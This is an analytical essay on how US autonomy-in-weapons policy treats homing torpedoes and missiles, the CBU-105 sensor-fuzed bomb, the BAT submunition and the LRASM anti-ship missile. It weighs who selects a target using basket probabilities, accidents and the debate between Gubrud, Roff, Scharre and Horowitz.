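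Treating the circle as the basket is another simplification. A seeker typically scans a wedge of sea in front of it. If it sweeps 30 degrees to either side, it must switch on about 7.2 kilometers before the middle of the 3.6-kilometer circle and have a range of 10.8 kilometers to cover the whole circle. The wedge then covers about 61 square kilometers, and in the busier sea the chance that it contains another ship rises from 33% to 46%. For the same reason, an update in flight brings its full benefit only if the seeker switches on later or ignores objects outside the smaller circle.

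Even if there is a second ship in the basket, the missile may still hit its intended target. If the seeker cannot tell the ships in the basket apart and locks on to one at random, the chance of hitting the wrong one is 1 − (1 − e^(−*dA*))/*dA*, or about 2% in the quiet sea and 18% in the busy one. The chance will be lower if the seeker can reject fishing boats, and may be higher if it picks the largest echo and the largest ship is a tanker.

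### Homing torpedoes and the AIM-120

The first homing torpedoes received no updates after launch and could barely tell one ship from another, so their crews had to rely on aim and surroundings. The German Wren ran at about 24 knots and took a little over half a minute to cover the 400 meters before its microphones switched on. A merchant ship doing 12 knots would have moved about 200 meters in that time.

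The Wren is a harder case than its short delay suggests, because its microphones stayed on for the rest of its run, which could be several kilometers, and the target might still have been out of their range when they switched on. The crew had to consider everything noisy along the torpedo's path, including their own submarine, and they had orders to dive and stay quiet after firing. Allied ships soon began towing noisemakers to draw the torpedo away from their propellers.

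The American equivalent was the Mk 24, or "Fido," a torpedo that aircraft dropped against submarines. It first saw combat in May 1943, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Aircrews typically dropped it close to where a U-boat had just dived. The torpedo circled underwater until microphones around its middle picked up the U-boat's sound, then steered toward it.

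Fido therefore searched for its target, if only over a small area and for a few minutes. The aircraft's crew knew which submarine they were attacking because they had just watched it dive, and another U-boat was unlikely to be in the same patch of sea. If they had dropped the torpedo where they had seen no submarine, hoping that one was there, nobody would have selected the submarine it sank.

A modern air-to-air missile such as the American AIM-120 can reduce some of the uncertainty about where its target will be by receiving updates in flight. On a long shot, it navigates by itself most of the way while the fighter that launched it tracks the target and sends corrections by data link. Near the end, the missile switches on its own radar. If the fighter turns away early to avoid being shot at, the corrections stop and the missile continues toward the target's last predicted position. The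 pilot has selected the same aircraft whether or not the corrections continue, but without them the missile's radar has to search more sky to find it.

A pilot can also fire an AIM-120 at close range without a radar track. Pilots call this a "mad dog" shot. The missile's seeker switches on almost immediately and homes in on the first aircraft it finds. If the only aircraft ahead is the enemy fighter that the pilot can see, the shot clearly meets the clause. It would not meet the clause if a friendly aircraft were in the same part of the sky, even though the pilot would be firing the same missile in the same way.

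### When the seeker finds something else

The best-known case of a homing missile hitting an unexpected ship is the strike that killed twelve men on the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies for the British force in the Falklands War. On May 25, 1982, two Argentine jets looking for the British aircraft carriers fired Exocet missiles at a large radar contact. An Exocet flies toward a predicted position and switches on a radar seeker for the last stretch. British warships fired chaff, clouds of metal-coated strips that produce a false radar echo. In the usual British account, the chaff drew the missiles away, and after flying through it they locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*.

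The pilots had selected an echo without being able to see which ship produced it, so it is hard to be certain that the missiles hit a different ship from the one the pilots fired at. The case does show that careful aiming by a crew has limits, because the defender can also put things into the basket, or steer a missile out of one basket and into another.

In May 2020 the Iranian frigate *Jamaran* hit an Iranian support ship, the *Konarak*, with an anti-ship missile during an exercise, and 19 sailors died. Iranian state media reported that the *Konarak* had put out a practice target and not moved far enough away from it. If that is right, the crews knew what and where the target was, but the procedure for keeping other ships away from it failed.

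In July 2016, a Taiwanese patrol boat in port launched an anti-ship missile by mistake during a drill. The missile flew about 75 kilometers and hit a fishing boat, killing its captain. Nobody had meant to fire at anything, but the seeker found the boat because it needs only a suitable radar echo and cannot check whether a person chose the ship that produced it.

These accidents alone don't give a failure rate, because that would also require a count of all the shots that went as planned. If the weapons were American, the accidents wouldn't necessarily change how the Pentagon classified them, since the category depends on intended use.

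Keeping other objects out of the basket also does not prevent a mistake about the target itself. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, and the missiles hit the aircraft the crew had selected. CNAS attributes the mistake to overload on the ship's commanders, who were dealing with several threats at once. It also cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused to misidentified targets, and people made most of those errors.

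### What eighty years of use can prove

Supporters of the US approach often cite the long history of homing weapons. Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observed that nearly every modern military uses them and asked whether they were "killer robots" too. Scharre also wrote that nobody was objecting to such weapons.

Scharre and Horowitz say that a weapon like the Wren works much like a rock or an arrow until its seeker switches on and corrects errors in the aim. People have attacked targets out of their sight since at least the invention of the catapult, and guidance has made weapons far more accurate. CNAS reports that half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets. A person who chooses a factory and hits the houses around it has selected a target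 but has little control over what the bombs destroy.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist and arms control advocate, objected that the US category of semi-autonomous weapons includes missiles that can search for targets after launch and "decide on their own that they have found them" (Gubrud 2015). He asked how an operator must specify a target under the policy (by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behavior) and whether the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved. He cited as a notorious example one of the newer missiles that can choose among the ships in a formation.

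Gubrud also had an explanation for why so few people objected to existing missiles. Etopia News (2015) quoted him as saying that some people who want to stop killer robots are afraid of the complexities and find it more convenient to pretend that the issue lies in the future. If he was right, the lack of objections is poor evidence that people had looked closely at homing missiles and found them acceptable. People may have stayed quiet only because a campaign against weapons that every major military already owns seemed hopeless.

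The history does not settle who selects the target. CNAS uses "selects" for both the operator, who selects the target or target group, and the weapon, which then "selects a particular target in its field of view." It says US forces long ago gave weapons their "proxy" to do this at the end of an attack. This is a fair description of the practice, but giving a proxy means letting another choose on one's behalf, which suggests that the weapon makes the final choice.

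CNAS distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. By this test, a missile fired at a known ship is semi-autonomous, and one sent to look for ships is autonomous. But the test only establishes that a person chose something before launch, and the missile may still hit something else.

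The long record is much better evidence about tactics. It suggests that crews can usually get the weapon to attack the target they chose when the flight is short, the surroundings are familiar and the target cannot go far. This supports treating the Wren, and most shots with an AIM-120, as human selection. It is weaker evidence about a missile that flies for ten minutes without updates toward a busy shipping lane, because the older shots were acceptable only because their basket was small, and this missile's is not.

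Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, treats autonomy as a spectrum that reflects how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. This suits homing munitions well, because a seeker has almost no discretion if only one object in the basket fits, and more with each additional object that does. Under the Pentagon's directive, though, officials need a yes-or-no answer to decide whether a weapon goes to senior review, and the word "maximize" doesn't supply a cutoff.

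### A missile with an AI seeker

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a next-generation missile in an air battle where communications don't work. A commander has authorized the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on a seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers into the one it identifies. Nobody can override the missile after launch. Horowitz considers the human decision the same as with an AIM-120, and writes that the difference is that the seeker "is now smarter."

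The example supports Horowitz's argument that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. An accountable person has decided to use force and another has decided to launch. But Horowitz doesn't state whether the missile would be semi-autonomous. That depends on whether the operator had chosen a particular aircraft, or group of aircraft, before firing, which the example doesn't specify.

Horowitz's description fits two cases that the directive treats differently. In the first, the operator has a radar track of one enemy bomber, knows that the sky around it is empty, and times the shot so that the seeker switches on close to the bomber. The acquisition basket clause then covers the missile, whatever kind of software is in its seeker. In the second, the operator knows only that enemy bombers are somewhere to the north, and launches the missile in that direction to find one. The operator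 has then specified a class of target, and the missile is autonomous under the directive.

The lack of communications makes the first version harder to achieve. If jamming also blocks updates from the launching aircraft, the missile must rely on a prediction made before launch. In another hypothetical case, a missile averages 1,000 meters per second over 60 kilometers and the target flies at 250 meters per second. During the one-minute flight, the target could move up to 15 kilometers from its last known position, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 707 square kilometers. The chance that the circle contains at least one other aircraft is about 7% if there is one per 10,000 square kilometers, and about 51% if there is one per 1,000. These figures ignore altitude and the time an aircraft needs to turn. A pilot might be confident that no other aircraft will be in the circle over the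 ocean, but not in a large air battle.

A better seeker would help in that battle. It could reject an airliner that an older radar seeker might have accepted, and Scharre and Horowitz are right that better target recognition can help a weapon hit what its operator chose. But if two enemy bombers of the same type are in the basket and the operator selected only one, a seeker that is excellent at recognizing bombers will accept either. Commanders may also be tempted to fire with less information, since the missile is less likely to hit something that isn't a bomber.

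The result would be different if the seeker could recognize an individual aircraft, for example by a small peculiarity in its shape or radar signals. The operator could then give the missile a description that fits only that aircraft and fire it into a crowded sky. The operator would have chosen that specific aircraft before launch, so it would matter less what else was in the basket.

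## Sensor-fuzed munitions that divide a group of vehicles among themselves

The CBU-105, an American anti-tank bomb, is for hitting many similar vehicles at once, whereas a homing missile is most likely to hit the target its operator chose when nothing else in the acquisition basket fits the seeker's target description. The aircrew picks a group of vehicles, and the bomb scatters 40 small warheads over it, each with its own sensors. The US counts this as an attack on a target that a person selected, although nobody chose any single vehicle.

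### How one bomb attacks a column

The CBU-105 is a cluster munition, a weapon that opens in the air and releases smaller ones, called submunitions. A drop from high altitude goes roughly as follows, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Devastating Impact of Sensor Fuzed Weapons* (1998) and the arms researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones:

1. The crew releases the bomb from as high as 20,000 feet. A tail kit corrects for the wind and steers it to a set of coordinates.
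2. At about 1,500 feet the casing opens and throws out ten canisters, which come down on parachutes for about 20 seconds.
3. Near the ground, each canister lets go of its parachute and fires a rocket motor, which makes it spin and climb. It then releases four warheads shaped like hockey pucks, known as skeets.
4. Each skeet spins through the air and scans the ground beneath it, with an infrared sensor for heat and a laser for the height of objects.
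5. If a skeet detects something that fits its target description, it explodes and drives a slug of copper down into the object. If it finds nothing, it destroys itself after eight seconds or at about 50 feet above the ground.

Each skeet passes over a different patch of ground and attacks what it finds there, so the skeets' flight paths mostly determine how the group is divided among them. Because the skeets work independently, two could hit the same tank while another escapes.

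CNAS gives the area that one bomb can cover as 1,500 by 500 feet (about 460 by 150 meters), or 15 acres if the skeets are released from higher up. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,500 by 500 feet is already about 17 acres. In 1998 Air Force officials gave 1,200 by 500 feet, or 14 acres, for the original bomb and 1,800 by 600 feet, or 25 acres, for an improved version that released its skeets from higher up. CNAS's first figure works out to an average of about 1,700 square meters per skeet, equal to a square with sides of about 40 meters.

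The CBU-105 was first used in combat in Iraq in 2003. Rick Burnham's Air Force news story *B-52 crews use 'smart-guided' cluster bomb* reported that B-52 crews dropped six of them on April 2 and destroyed a column of Iraqi tanks heading south out of Baghdad. US Central Command dated the strike to April 1 and said it was meant to stop the column from reaching coalition troops, according to AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003). Neither account gives the number of tanks, so we cannot work out how many of the six bombs' 240 skeets hit anything. US forces used 88 of the bombs, with 3,520 skeets, over the whole invasion, according to Air Force figures in Human Rights Watch's *Weapons Used in the Air War*, but much less is public about the other 82 bombs.

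### Why the US counts the group as the target

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific target group without deciding which of its members to hit, and a column of tanks closely matches one of the Department of Defense's examples of such a group. CNAS accepts that each of the bomb's skeets selects a particular vehicle, but reports that the Department considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person selected the group. Scharre and Horowitz likewise classify it as a weapon with a human in the loop.

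CNAS supports this conclusion with a line from the 2012 directive's rule on uncrewed platforms that lose contact with their operators. That rule did not apply to a bomb dropped by a crewed B-52. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon supports the conclusion better because it explicitly covers specific target groups.

However, the operator chooses a column, while the tail kit receives coordinates and the skeets carry a description of a kind of vehicle. Neither the coordinates nor the description identifies the column. The skeets hit the chosen column only if it is at those coordinates when they start to search and nothing else there fits the description.

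In a low-level drop from 300 feet, the canisters come out after about a second and hang on their parachutes for about eight more. In those nine seconds, a column moving at 30 kilometers an hour covers roughly 75 meters. From 20,000 feet, the bomb needs at least 34 seconds to fall to 1,500 feet, even without air resistance, and the canisters then take about another 20. In that time the column moves at least 450 meters, nearly the full length of the pattern, so the crew has to aim at where the vehicles will be.

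The pilot doesn't always choose the group of vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine described three ways to aim the bomb. A pilot could find the vehicles with the aircraft's own sensors, go where a radar aircraft had reported them, or use a location supplied by an outside sensor without ever having to see the target. In the third case, someone else may still have selected the column, such as an officer who watched it on a radar screen. But if a sensor only reported movement at a location and the crew bombed that location, it is hard to say that anyone selected a group.

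### A bus or an ambulance inside the pattern

Suppose a bus is stuck between two tanks in the column, or an ambulance is driving along a side road 50 meters away. Whether a skeet would attack either vehicle depends first on the skeet's target description, which is broader than "tank." *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, lists the intended targets as "armored and support vehicles" and describes an upgrade that made the weapon work better against cooler and softer ones. Support vehicles include trucks, and a bus is about as large and warm as an army truck. Sensors for heat and height are also poorly suited to recognizing a red cross on an ambulance's roof.

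A skeet that fired at a nearby vehicle instead of the bus might still hurt the people in the bus. According to Jenzen-Jones, the skeet's copper liner has a ring of 16 small dents around its center, which produce extra fragments that can hit people and unarmored vehicles near the main target.

An operator who orders an attack on "that tank column" has named a group that doesn't include the bus. Counting everything in the footprint as selected would include the bus, along with any car that turned onto the road while the canisters were on their parachutes. That would treat the operator as having chosen an area rather than a group, and a boundary alone doesn't amount to target selection under the US directive.

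More accurately, the operator selected only the military vehicles they had identified as the group. A skeet that hits the bus has selected a target that no person chose. The Pentagon would call this an unintended engagement, but the bomb would still be semi-autonomous. The same applies to a tank from another unit parked in the pattern, which may be a lawful target but wasn't in the group.

If the crew saw the bus and dropped the bomb anyway, they accepted a risk to its passengers, and the law of war has separate rules on whether they were allowed to. Accepting that risk isn't the same as choosing the bus as a target. But the case differs from ordinary collateral damage, because an ordinary bomb harms a bus that is close to a tank, while a skeet can aim at the bus itself, even if the nearest tank is 100 meters away.

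This is more likely because the bomb has far more warheads than most columns have vehicles, and it keeps attacking after it has hit as many vehicles as the operator saw. Even if a different skeet hits each of ten tanks, at least 30 skeets are left over, and any of them can attack another vehicle that fits the target profile. The pattern is also much wider than a road. If the tanks are on a ten-meter-wide road through the middle of a 150-meter-wide pattern, more than 90% of the pattern's area is off the road.

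A crew can make up for this as it would with a homing missile, by making sure that nothing else in the basket fits the target profile. That is fairly easy in open desert but very hard in a town, where the law of war also restricts treating separate military objectives as a single target.

An attack in Yemen shows what can happen when there is no clear group of vehicles to target. Around 11 a.m. on a market day in April 2015, aircraft of the Saudi-led coalition dropped a CBU-105 near the village of al-Amar. A resident told Human Rights Watch that hundreds of visitors abandoned their cars and fled when they saw the parachutes. Researchers found six small craters in the asphalt. The attack wounded two or three people, and medical staff described at least two of them as civilians. Residents said the nearest military target was a base two to three kilometers away.

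A Saudi spokesman said the coalition had used the weapon against armored vehicles. But Human Rights Watch (2016) counted at least six CBU-105 strikes in Yemen and found no sign of armored vehicles, intact or destroyed, at any of the sites it documented. This casts doubt on whether anyone had picked out a group of vehicles before the drop, though it doesn't establish what the skeets detected at al-Amar, or that they hit any of the abandoned cars. If nobody had picked out a group, the skeets were searching an area for anything that fit their target profile, even though the bomb was the same model the US had used on the column in Iraq.

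### A submunition that had to find the column again

The CBU-105 reaches its target within about a minute of release, but the Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition, or BAT, would have attacked columns much farther away. The US Army planned to put 13 of these unpowered gliders in a ground-launched missile with a range of more than 80 miles. An acoustic sensor would detect running tank engines, and an infrared seeker would then guide each glider into a vehicle.

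The BATs were supposed to divide the group more systematically than skeets do. According to *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II*, a 1997 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), each would choose one vehicle within its own assigned segment of the formation. The segments were based on the sound of the column and were meant to keep the BATs from all attacking the same tank.

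Lockheed Martin's *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II Missile Successfully Completes Developmental Test* (2000) describes an August 2000 test in which soldiers fired a missile 75 miles at 21 remotely controlled moving targets, and seven of its 13 BAT submunitions hit. At least 14 targets were therefore not hit, and nobody at the launcher decided which. If the operator selected the whole group, that is no more troubling than with the CBU-105. But the test range contained only the intended targets, so the result doesn't show whether BATs could find the right column among several.

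The age of the last sighting would have been a bigger difficulty than the flight time. At an assumed average of 1,000 meters per second, the missile would need about two minutes to fly 75 miles, and a column moving at 30 kilometers an hour would cover one kilometer in that time. If the last sighting was already 20 minutes old at launch, the column could be 11 kilometers from where it was seen by the time the missile arrived.

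The Army wanted the BAT to cope with such delays. The Federation of American Scientists' *ATACMS Block II/ Brilliant Anti-armor Technology (BAT)* explains that the submunition could glide and search over a large area, which allowed for uncertainty about the target's location and a varying delay between the decision and the shot. The missile therefore needed no updates in flight. A larger search area makes the BATs more likely to find a column that has moved, but it also weakens the link to the operator's choice because they are more likely to find a different column.

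Suppose the chosen column pulls off the road and switches off its engines, and a second column drives past. The basic BAT attacked moving vehicles, so it would probably fail to detect the first column and home in on the second. An observer might see tanks burning in roughly the right place and conclude that the strike had gone as planned. A planned upgrade would have let BATs find cold, stationary vehicles as well, but they could then have attacked either column, because they had no way to distinguish the one the operator had selected.

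As with the scattered tanks, whether the BATs attack the group the operator chose depends on what people know about the surroundings. CNAS puts the BAT in the same category as the CBU-105. That classification is fair only if the operator knows where the column is at launch and knows that no other armor is within the BATs' reach.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) estimated that a loaded missile cost almost $2.6 million in 1991 dollars. The Army ended the program after fiscal year 2003 to pay for other priorities. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons nine years later, so it never had to decide whether choosing a group of vehicles for this missile to attack counted as selecting the targets.

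### The treaty test of a "single target object"

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty that bans cluster munitions for the countries that have joined it, deals with sensor-fuzed munitions directly. Article 2(2)(c), reproduced in the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall's *Convention on cluster munitions*, exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions. The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS, two artillery shells that work on the same principle as the CBU-105, meet them. Each shell releases two submunitions that scan the ground for vehicles and fire a slug down into what they find. The SMArt 155's submunitions descend on parachutes, and BONUS's descend on small wings.

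| Condition | CBU-105 | SMArt 155 and BONUS |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No (40) | Yes (two) |
| Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms | No (3.4 kg) | Yes |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes |

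The CBU-105 fails the treaty's requirements on number and weight, even though its skeets pick out single vehicles just as the shells' submunitions do. Textron, its manufacturer, didn't regard the skeets as submunitions, but Jenzen-Jones points out that they fit the treaty's definition. The weapon would still fail if its ten canisters were counted as the submunitions instead. They are heavy enough, but the limit is nine, and each canister can attack up to four vehicles rather than one.

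The last two conditions require safety features but don't set a maximum failure rate. After at least three attacks in Yemen, Human Rights Watch found canisters with skeets still attached. Jenzen-Jones explains that a skeet cannot arm until its canister has spun up and released it, so the attached skeets may have been less dangerous than ordinary unexploded bomblets. But workers at one of the sites photographed a loose skeet on the ground.

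The "single target object" condition concerns how precisely the machine picks. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) words it as "a target that is a single object," which makes it even clearer that the condition is about the number of objects. The object doesn't have to be one that a person chose, or even a military one. A submunition that homed in on a single bus would meet this condition. The stated purpose of the exemption is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the danger of unexploded submunitions. A sensor that singles out one vehicle helps with the first, whether a person or the machine chooses the vehicle.

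Under the US directive, the answer depends on what the person picked, so the two tests can give opposite results. If a gunner fires a SMArt 155 at a crossroads because enemy tanks sometimes use it, without knowing whether any are there, the gunner has specified only a place and a class of target. The shell is therefore selecting the target under the directive, even though the treaty allows the shell. When a B-52 crew drops a CBU-105 on a column of tanks that it has identified, the crew has selected the target under the directive, but the treaty, which the US has not joined, bans its members from using the bomb at all.

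According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force is gradually replacing its older cluster bombs with weapons that spray fragments from one large warhead. These weapons leave no unexploded submunitions, and no sensor selects among the vehicles below. They also cannot avoid hitting a bus in the middle of the column, whereas a skeet might not have fired at it.

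## The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the choice of one ship in a fleet

Unlike the CBU-105, which attacks whichever vehicles its skeets detect, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is designed to find and attack only one ship in a group. This US cruise missile may do so while out of contact with its operators. In 2014 and 2015 it became the main example in an argument about when selection happens. One side held that a person selects the target by deciding which ship to attack. The other held that the missile makes the choice that matters, when its software matches a description to a ship.

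### What the missile does

Public descriptions of an attack add up to roughly this:

1. An aircraft launches the missile toward an area where someone has reported enemy ships. The missile gets there by satellite and inertial navigation.
2. It cruises at medium altitude and changes course to avoid threats that the planners didn't expect.
3. Near the group, it detects the ships with a radio-frequency sensor and an infrared camera.
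4. Its software compares them with a target description and picks the one to hit.
5. It drops to just above the waves, follows a path meant to defeat the ship's defenses, and strikes.

Only part of this account comes from official statements. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command, credits "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" with letting the missile use "less-precise target cueing data to pinpoint specific targets." According to the page, the missile also depends less than others on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Media Kit* describes a weapon with several kinds of sensor and a data link that engages "pre-determined targets." The details about cruising altitude and the low final approach come from a trade press article, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build sensor fusion anti-ship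 missile*. The details about unexpected threats and the planned final approach come from Mark Gubrud's description of a Lockheed Martin promotional video. Such a video is better evidence of what the company wanted to sell than of what the missile can do.

"Specific" and "pre-determined" suggest that a person has chosen the ship, but not how. A pre-determined target could be one particular cruiser or any cruiser of a certain type. *Τον 500ό αντιπλοϊκό πύραυλο μεγάλης εμβέλειας παρέλαβε το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ* (Δημητράτος, 2026), a Greek news report, goes further than the Navy and the maker and describes a missile that finds the most powerful enemy ships by itself. If that is right, people can give LRASM a rule for ranking ships and leave it to apply the rule. The official wording neither confirms nor excludes this.

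The word "semi-autonomous" on these pages doesn't help much either, because NAVAIR applies it to the missile's guidance and Lockheed Martin's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* applies it to navigation. An undated page from Army Recognition, a trade outlet, describes the missile's reduced need for outside help in very similar words but calls it an "autonomous capability."

Recognition matters because the missile's range is long enough for the target to move far during the flight. Δημητράτος gives Lockheed Martin's figure for the range as 320 to 480 kilometers, though the exact number is secret. At an assumed speed of 250 meters per second, the flight takes 21 to 32 minutes. In that time, a ship moving at 15 meters per second could travel 19 to 29 kilometers from its last reported position, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,160 to 2,610 square kilometers. If there were one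 other ship per 1,000 square kilometers, the circle would contain one to three others on average.

A crew firing a homing torpedo can try to make sure that only one ship is in the acquisition basket. With LRASM this often won't work, because the escorts sailing next to the target would still be in the basket even after a perfect last-minute update. That makes it hard to fit the missile into the US directive's acquisition basket clause.

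The missile can still be semi-autonomous in two other ways. The operator might select one ship, which the missile then recognizes among its neighbors. Or the operator might select the whole flotilla as a specific target group, which makes every warship in it a selected target. How well the missile recognizes ships matters in the first case but hardly at all in the second, provided that no ships from outside the flotilla are nearby.

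### From experiment to mass production

LRASM was experimental when the argument about it began, but it is now a standard weapon. According to Δημητράτος, the US Navy announced on December 1, 2026 that it had received its 500th, and the Air Force plans to buy up to 11,200 LRASMs and closely related land-attack missiles over the next five to seven years. B-1B bombers and F/A-18E/F fighters already carry it, according to Defence Industry Europe. The Air Force revealed in June that the B-2 stealth bomber can fire it too, after a live exercise described in *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX* (D'Urso, 2026). The B-52 is next, according to *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* (Newdick, 2026). The Navy finished a first phase of flight tests on the F-35C in April, according to *Enhancing Capability and Integration* (Lockheed Martin, 2026).

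A longer-range version, the C-3, is late. The Navy planned to field it by fall 2026, according to Everstine in *U.S. Navy Plans AGM-158C-3, AARGM-ER Fielding In Fall 2026*, but in early December Δημητράτος still described it as under development, with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometers. At the same assumed speeds, a flight of that distance would take 67 minutes, and by then the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometers. Keller, in *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*, expects machine learning to help the C-3 identify targets and plan routes. The farther the missile flies without updates, the more the result depends on its software's ability to tell one ship from another.

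### The 2013 test and the Pentagon's answer

*Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014), a New York Times article, is the best-known account of the missile in operation. In the fall of 2013, a B-1 bomber launched an experimental LRASM off Southern California. The pilots directed it at first, but halfway to its destination it cut communication with them. It then "decided which of three ships to attack," in Markoff's words, and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

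The test showed that the missile could find and hit a ship without help. Whether the missile chose the ship depends on what the engineers had loaded into it. If they gave it a description that fitted only the freighter, they had chosen the ship and the missile recognized it. If they gave it a rule for ranking whatever it found, nobody needed to know beforehand which of the three ships it would hit. *'Smart bombs' that can pick whom to kill*, Gulf News' reprint of Markoff's article, reports that the company and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that first developed the missile, declined to explain how it decides on targets because that information is classified.

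The Pentagon told Markoff that LRASM was only semi-autonomous and that humans were sufficiently represented in its targeting decisions. It therefore didn't need the senior review for autonomous weapons. Gubrud (2015) had asked officials the same question in December 2013, at a DARPA robotics competition near Miami, and got no answer. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that wrote the directive, was less definite, telling Markoff, "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line."

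### Gubrud's case that the missile makes the choice

Gubrud's article appeared on April 12, 2015, the day before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. He begins by pointing out that, under the directive, a person can select a target before the weapon starts looking for it, so a weapon on what he calls "a hunting mission" can still be semi-autonomous. He therefore thinks it important to know exactly what the person has to do. Selection could mean that a commander makes a decision, an operator enters commands, or somebody answers "Go" after the weapon reports what it has found.

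Gubrud listed several ways of specifying a target, such as name, type, location and behavior, and they differ a lot in how a missile can use them. A missile can use a ship's name only after someone turns it into something a sensor can measure, such as a radar outline. A type fits every ship of that type, and a moving ship's location is out of date within minutes. No sensor measures allegiance, so software would have to infer it from the kind of ship or the signals it sends. A ship's behavior can change during the missile's flight. Gubrud also asked how a weapon sets priorities if it finds a group but can attack only some of its members, a question that suits LRASM especially well.

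His main argument is about what happens when the missile arrives. An antenna collects radar waves, and a lens focuses infrared light on a sensor. These signals vary with the angle of view, and bad weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade them. The software compares them with its database and scores how well the object matches the criteria. The missile attacks if the score exceeds a threshold, which has to be lower than complete certainty because otherwise the missile would never hit anything.

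Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the chosen ship sails with four others. With a low threshold, the chosen ship passes 95% of the time and each of the others passes 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong ship passes is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A stricter threshold might let each wrong ship through only 1% of the time, which cuts that chance to about 4%, but the chosen ship might then pass only 80% of the time. People can set the threshold long before launch, but the software applies it to real ships during the attack.

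Gubrud compares this to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. The "specific" target that a distant person has selected becomes "a Platonic ideal," and the weapon "can only take aim at shadows." LRASM itself determines whether its sensor readings come from the ship the person has in mind. Gubrud concludes that people who use such weapons are delegating fatal decisions to machines.

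A missile can hit a ship that no person chose, even when people have chosen its target. In 1988, according to Gulf News, the US Navy test-fired a Harpoon, an older anti-ship missile, without a warhead. The missile mistook an Indian freighter that had strayed onto the test range for the target the Navy had chosen. It hit the freighter's bridge and killed a crew member.

Gubrud derives from this a rule he calls "autonomy without mystery." A system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. Doing what its users wanted doesn't make it semi-autonomous, because that "just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." He calls a weapon "nearly autonomous" if it automates most of the attack but still needs a person, and he worries about those that need only a "Go" from a person, because that step would be easy to remove.

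In an email that Etopia News published, he explained why he focused on the semi-autonomous category. He thought the arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun and consisted almost entirely of weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous, so a treaty that left them out would miss nearly everything he wanted to stop.

### Roff's "distinction without a difference"

Gubrud borrowed the phrase "a distinction without a difference" from Heather Roff, another critic of the US definitions, who had used it to describe autonomous versus semi-autonomous weapons. Roff's 2015 Duck of Minerva post, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, divides a weapon's work into trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A semi-autonomous weapon does some of these by itself. Roff placed LRASM near ordinary fire-and-forget weapons but considered it more sophisticated because it can select its own target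 from a group of potentially valid ones. Roff found it unclear who made that decision, or how.

The post's strongest point is that the operator could be the airman who pushes the button, the commander who gives the order, or the programmer who chose the data that trained the software to recognize ships. If the programmer counts, a human has "selected" everything the software learned to attack, and militaries could call any weapon semi-autonomous.

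The policy defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, though Roff wrote that it didn't define the term. That definition would seem to rule out a programmer who does neither. Someone who picks 10,000 pictures of warships for a training set also hasn't decided to attack any particular ship. The distinction holds as long as selection requires a decision about ships that exist at the time of the order. Roff is right that the label means little if a military never has to show who made that decision. A year later, in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons* (2016), Roff was still asking what "select" and "intervention" meant in the US definition.

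### Scharre and Horowitz's test of the human decision

Scharre and Horowitz published their own test in February 2015, after a series of exchanges with Gubrud. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if people intend it to find and attack particular targets that no human has decided to attack. It is semi-autonomous if people intend it to attack only individual targets or specific groups that a human has decided to attack. The result depends on what the person knows and decides at launch, and what the machine does afterward matters only if it goes beyond that decision.

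Scharre and Horowitz compared two people, each about to launch a weapon that nobody can recall. One has decided which ship, or which group of ships, to attack, while the other has decided to send a weapon to search a wide area for a general class of target, without knowing what it will hit. They regard these as very different decisions even if the two weapons have the same seeker. They suggested that "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" might be clearer names than semi-autonomous and autonomous.

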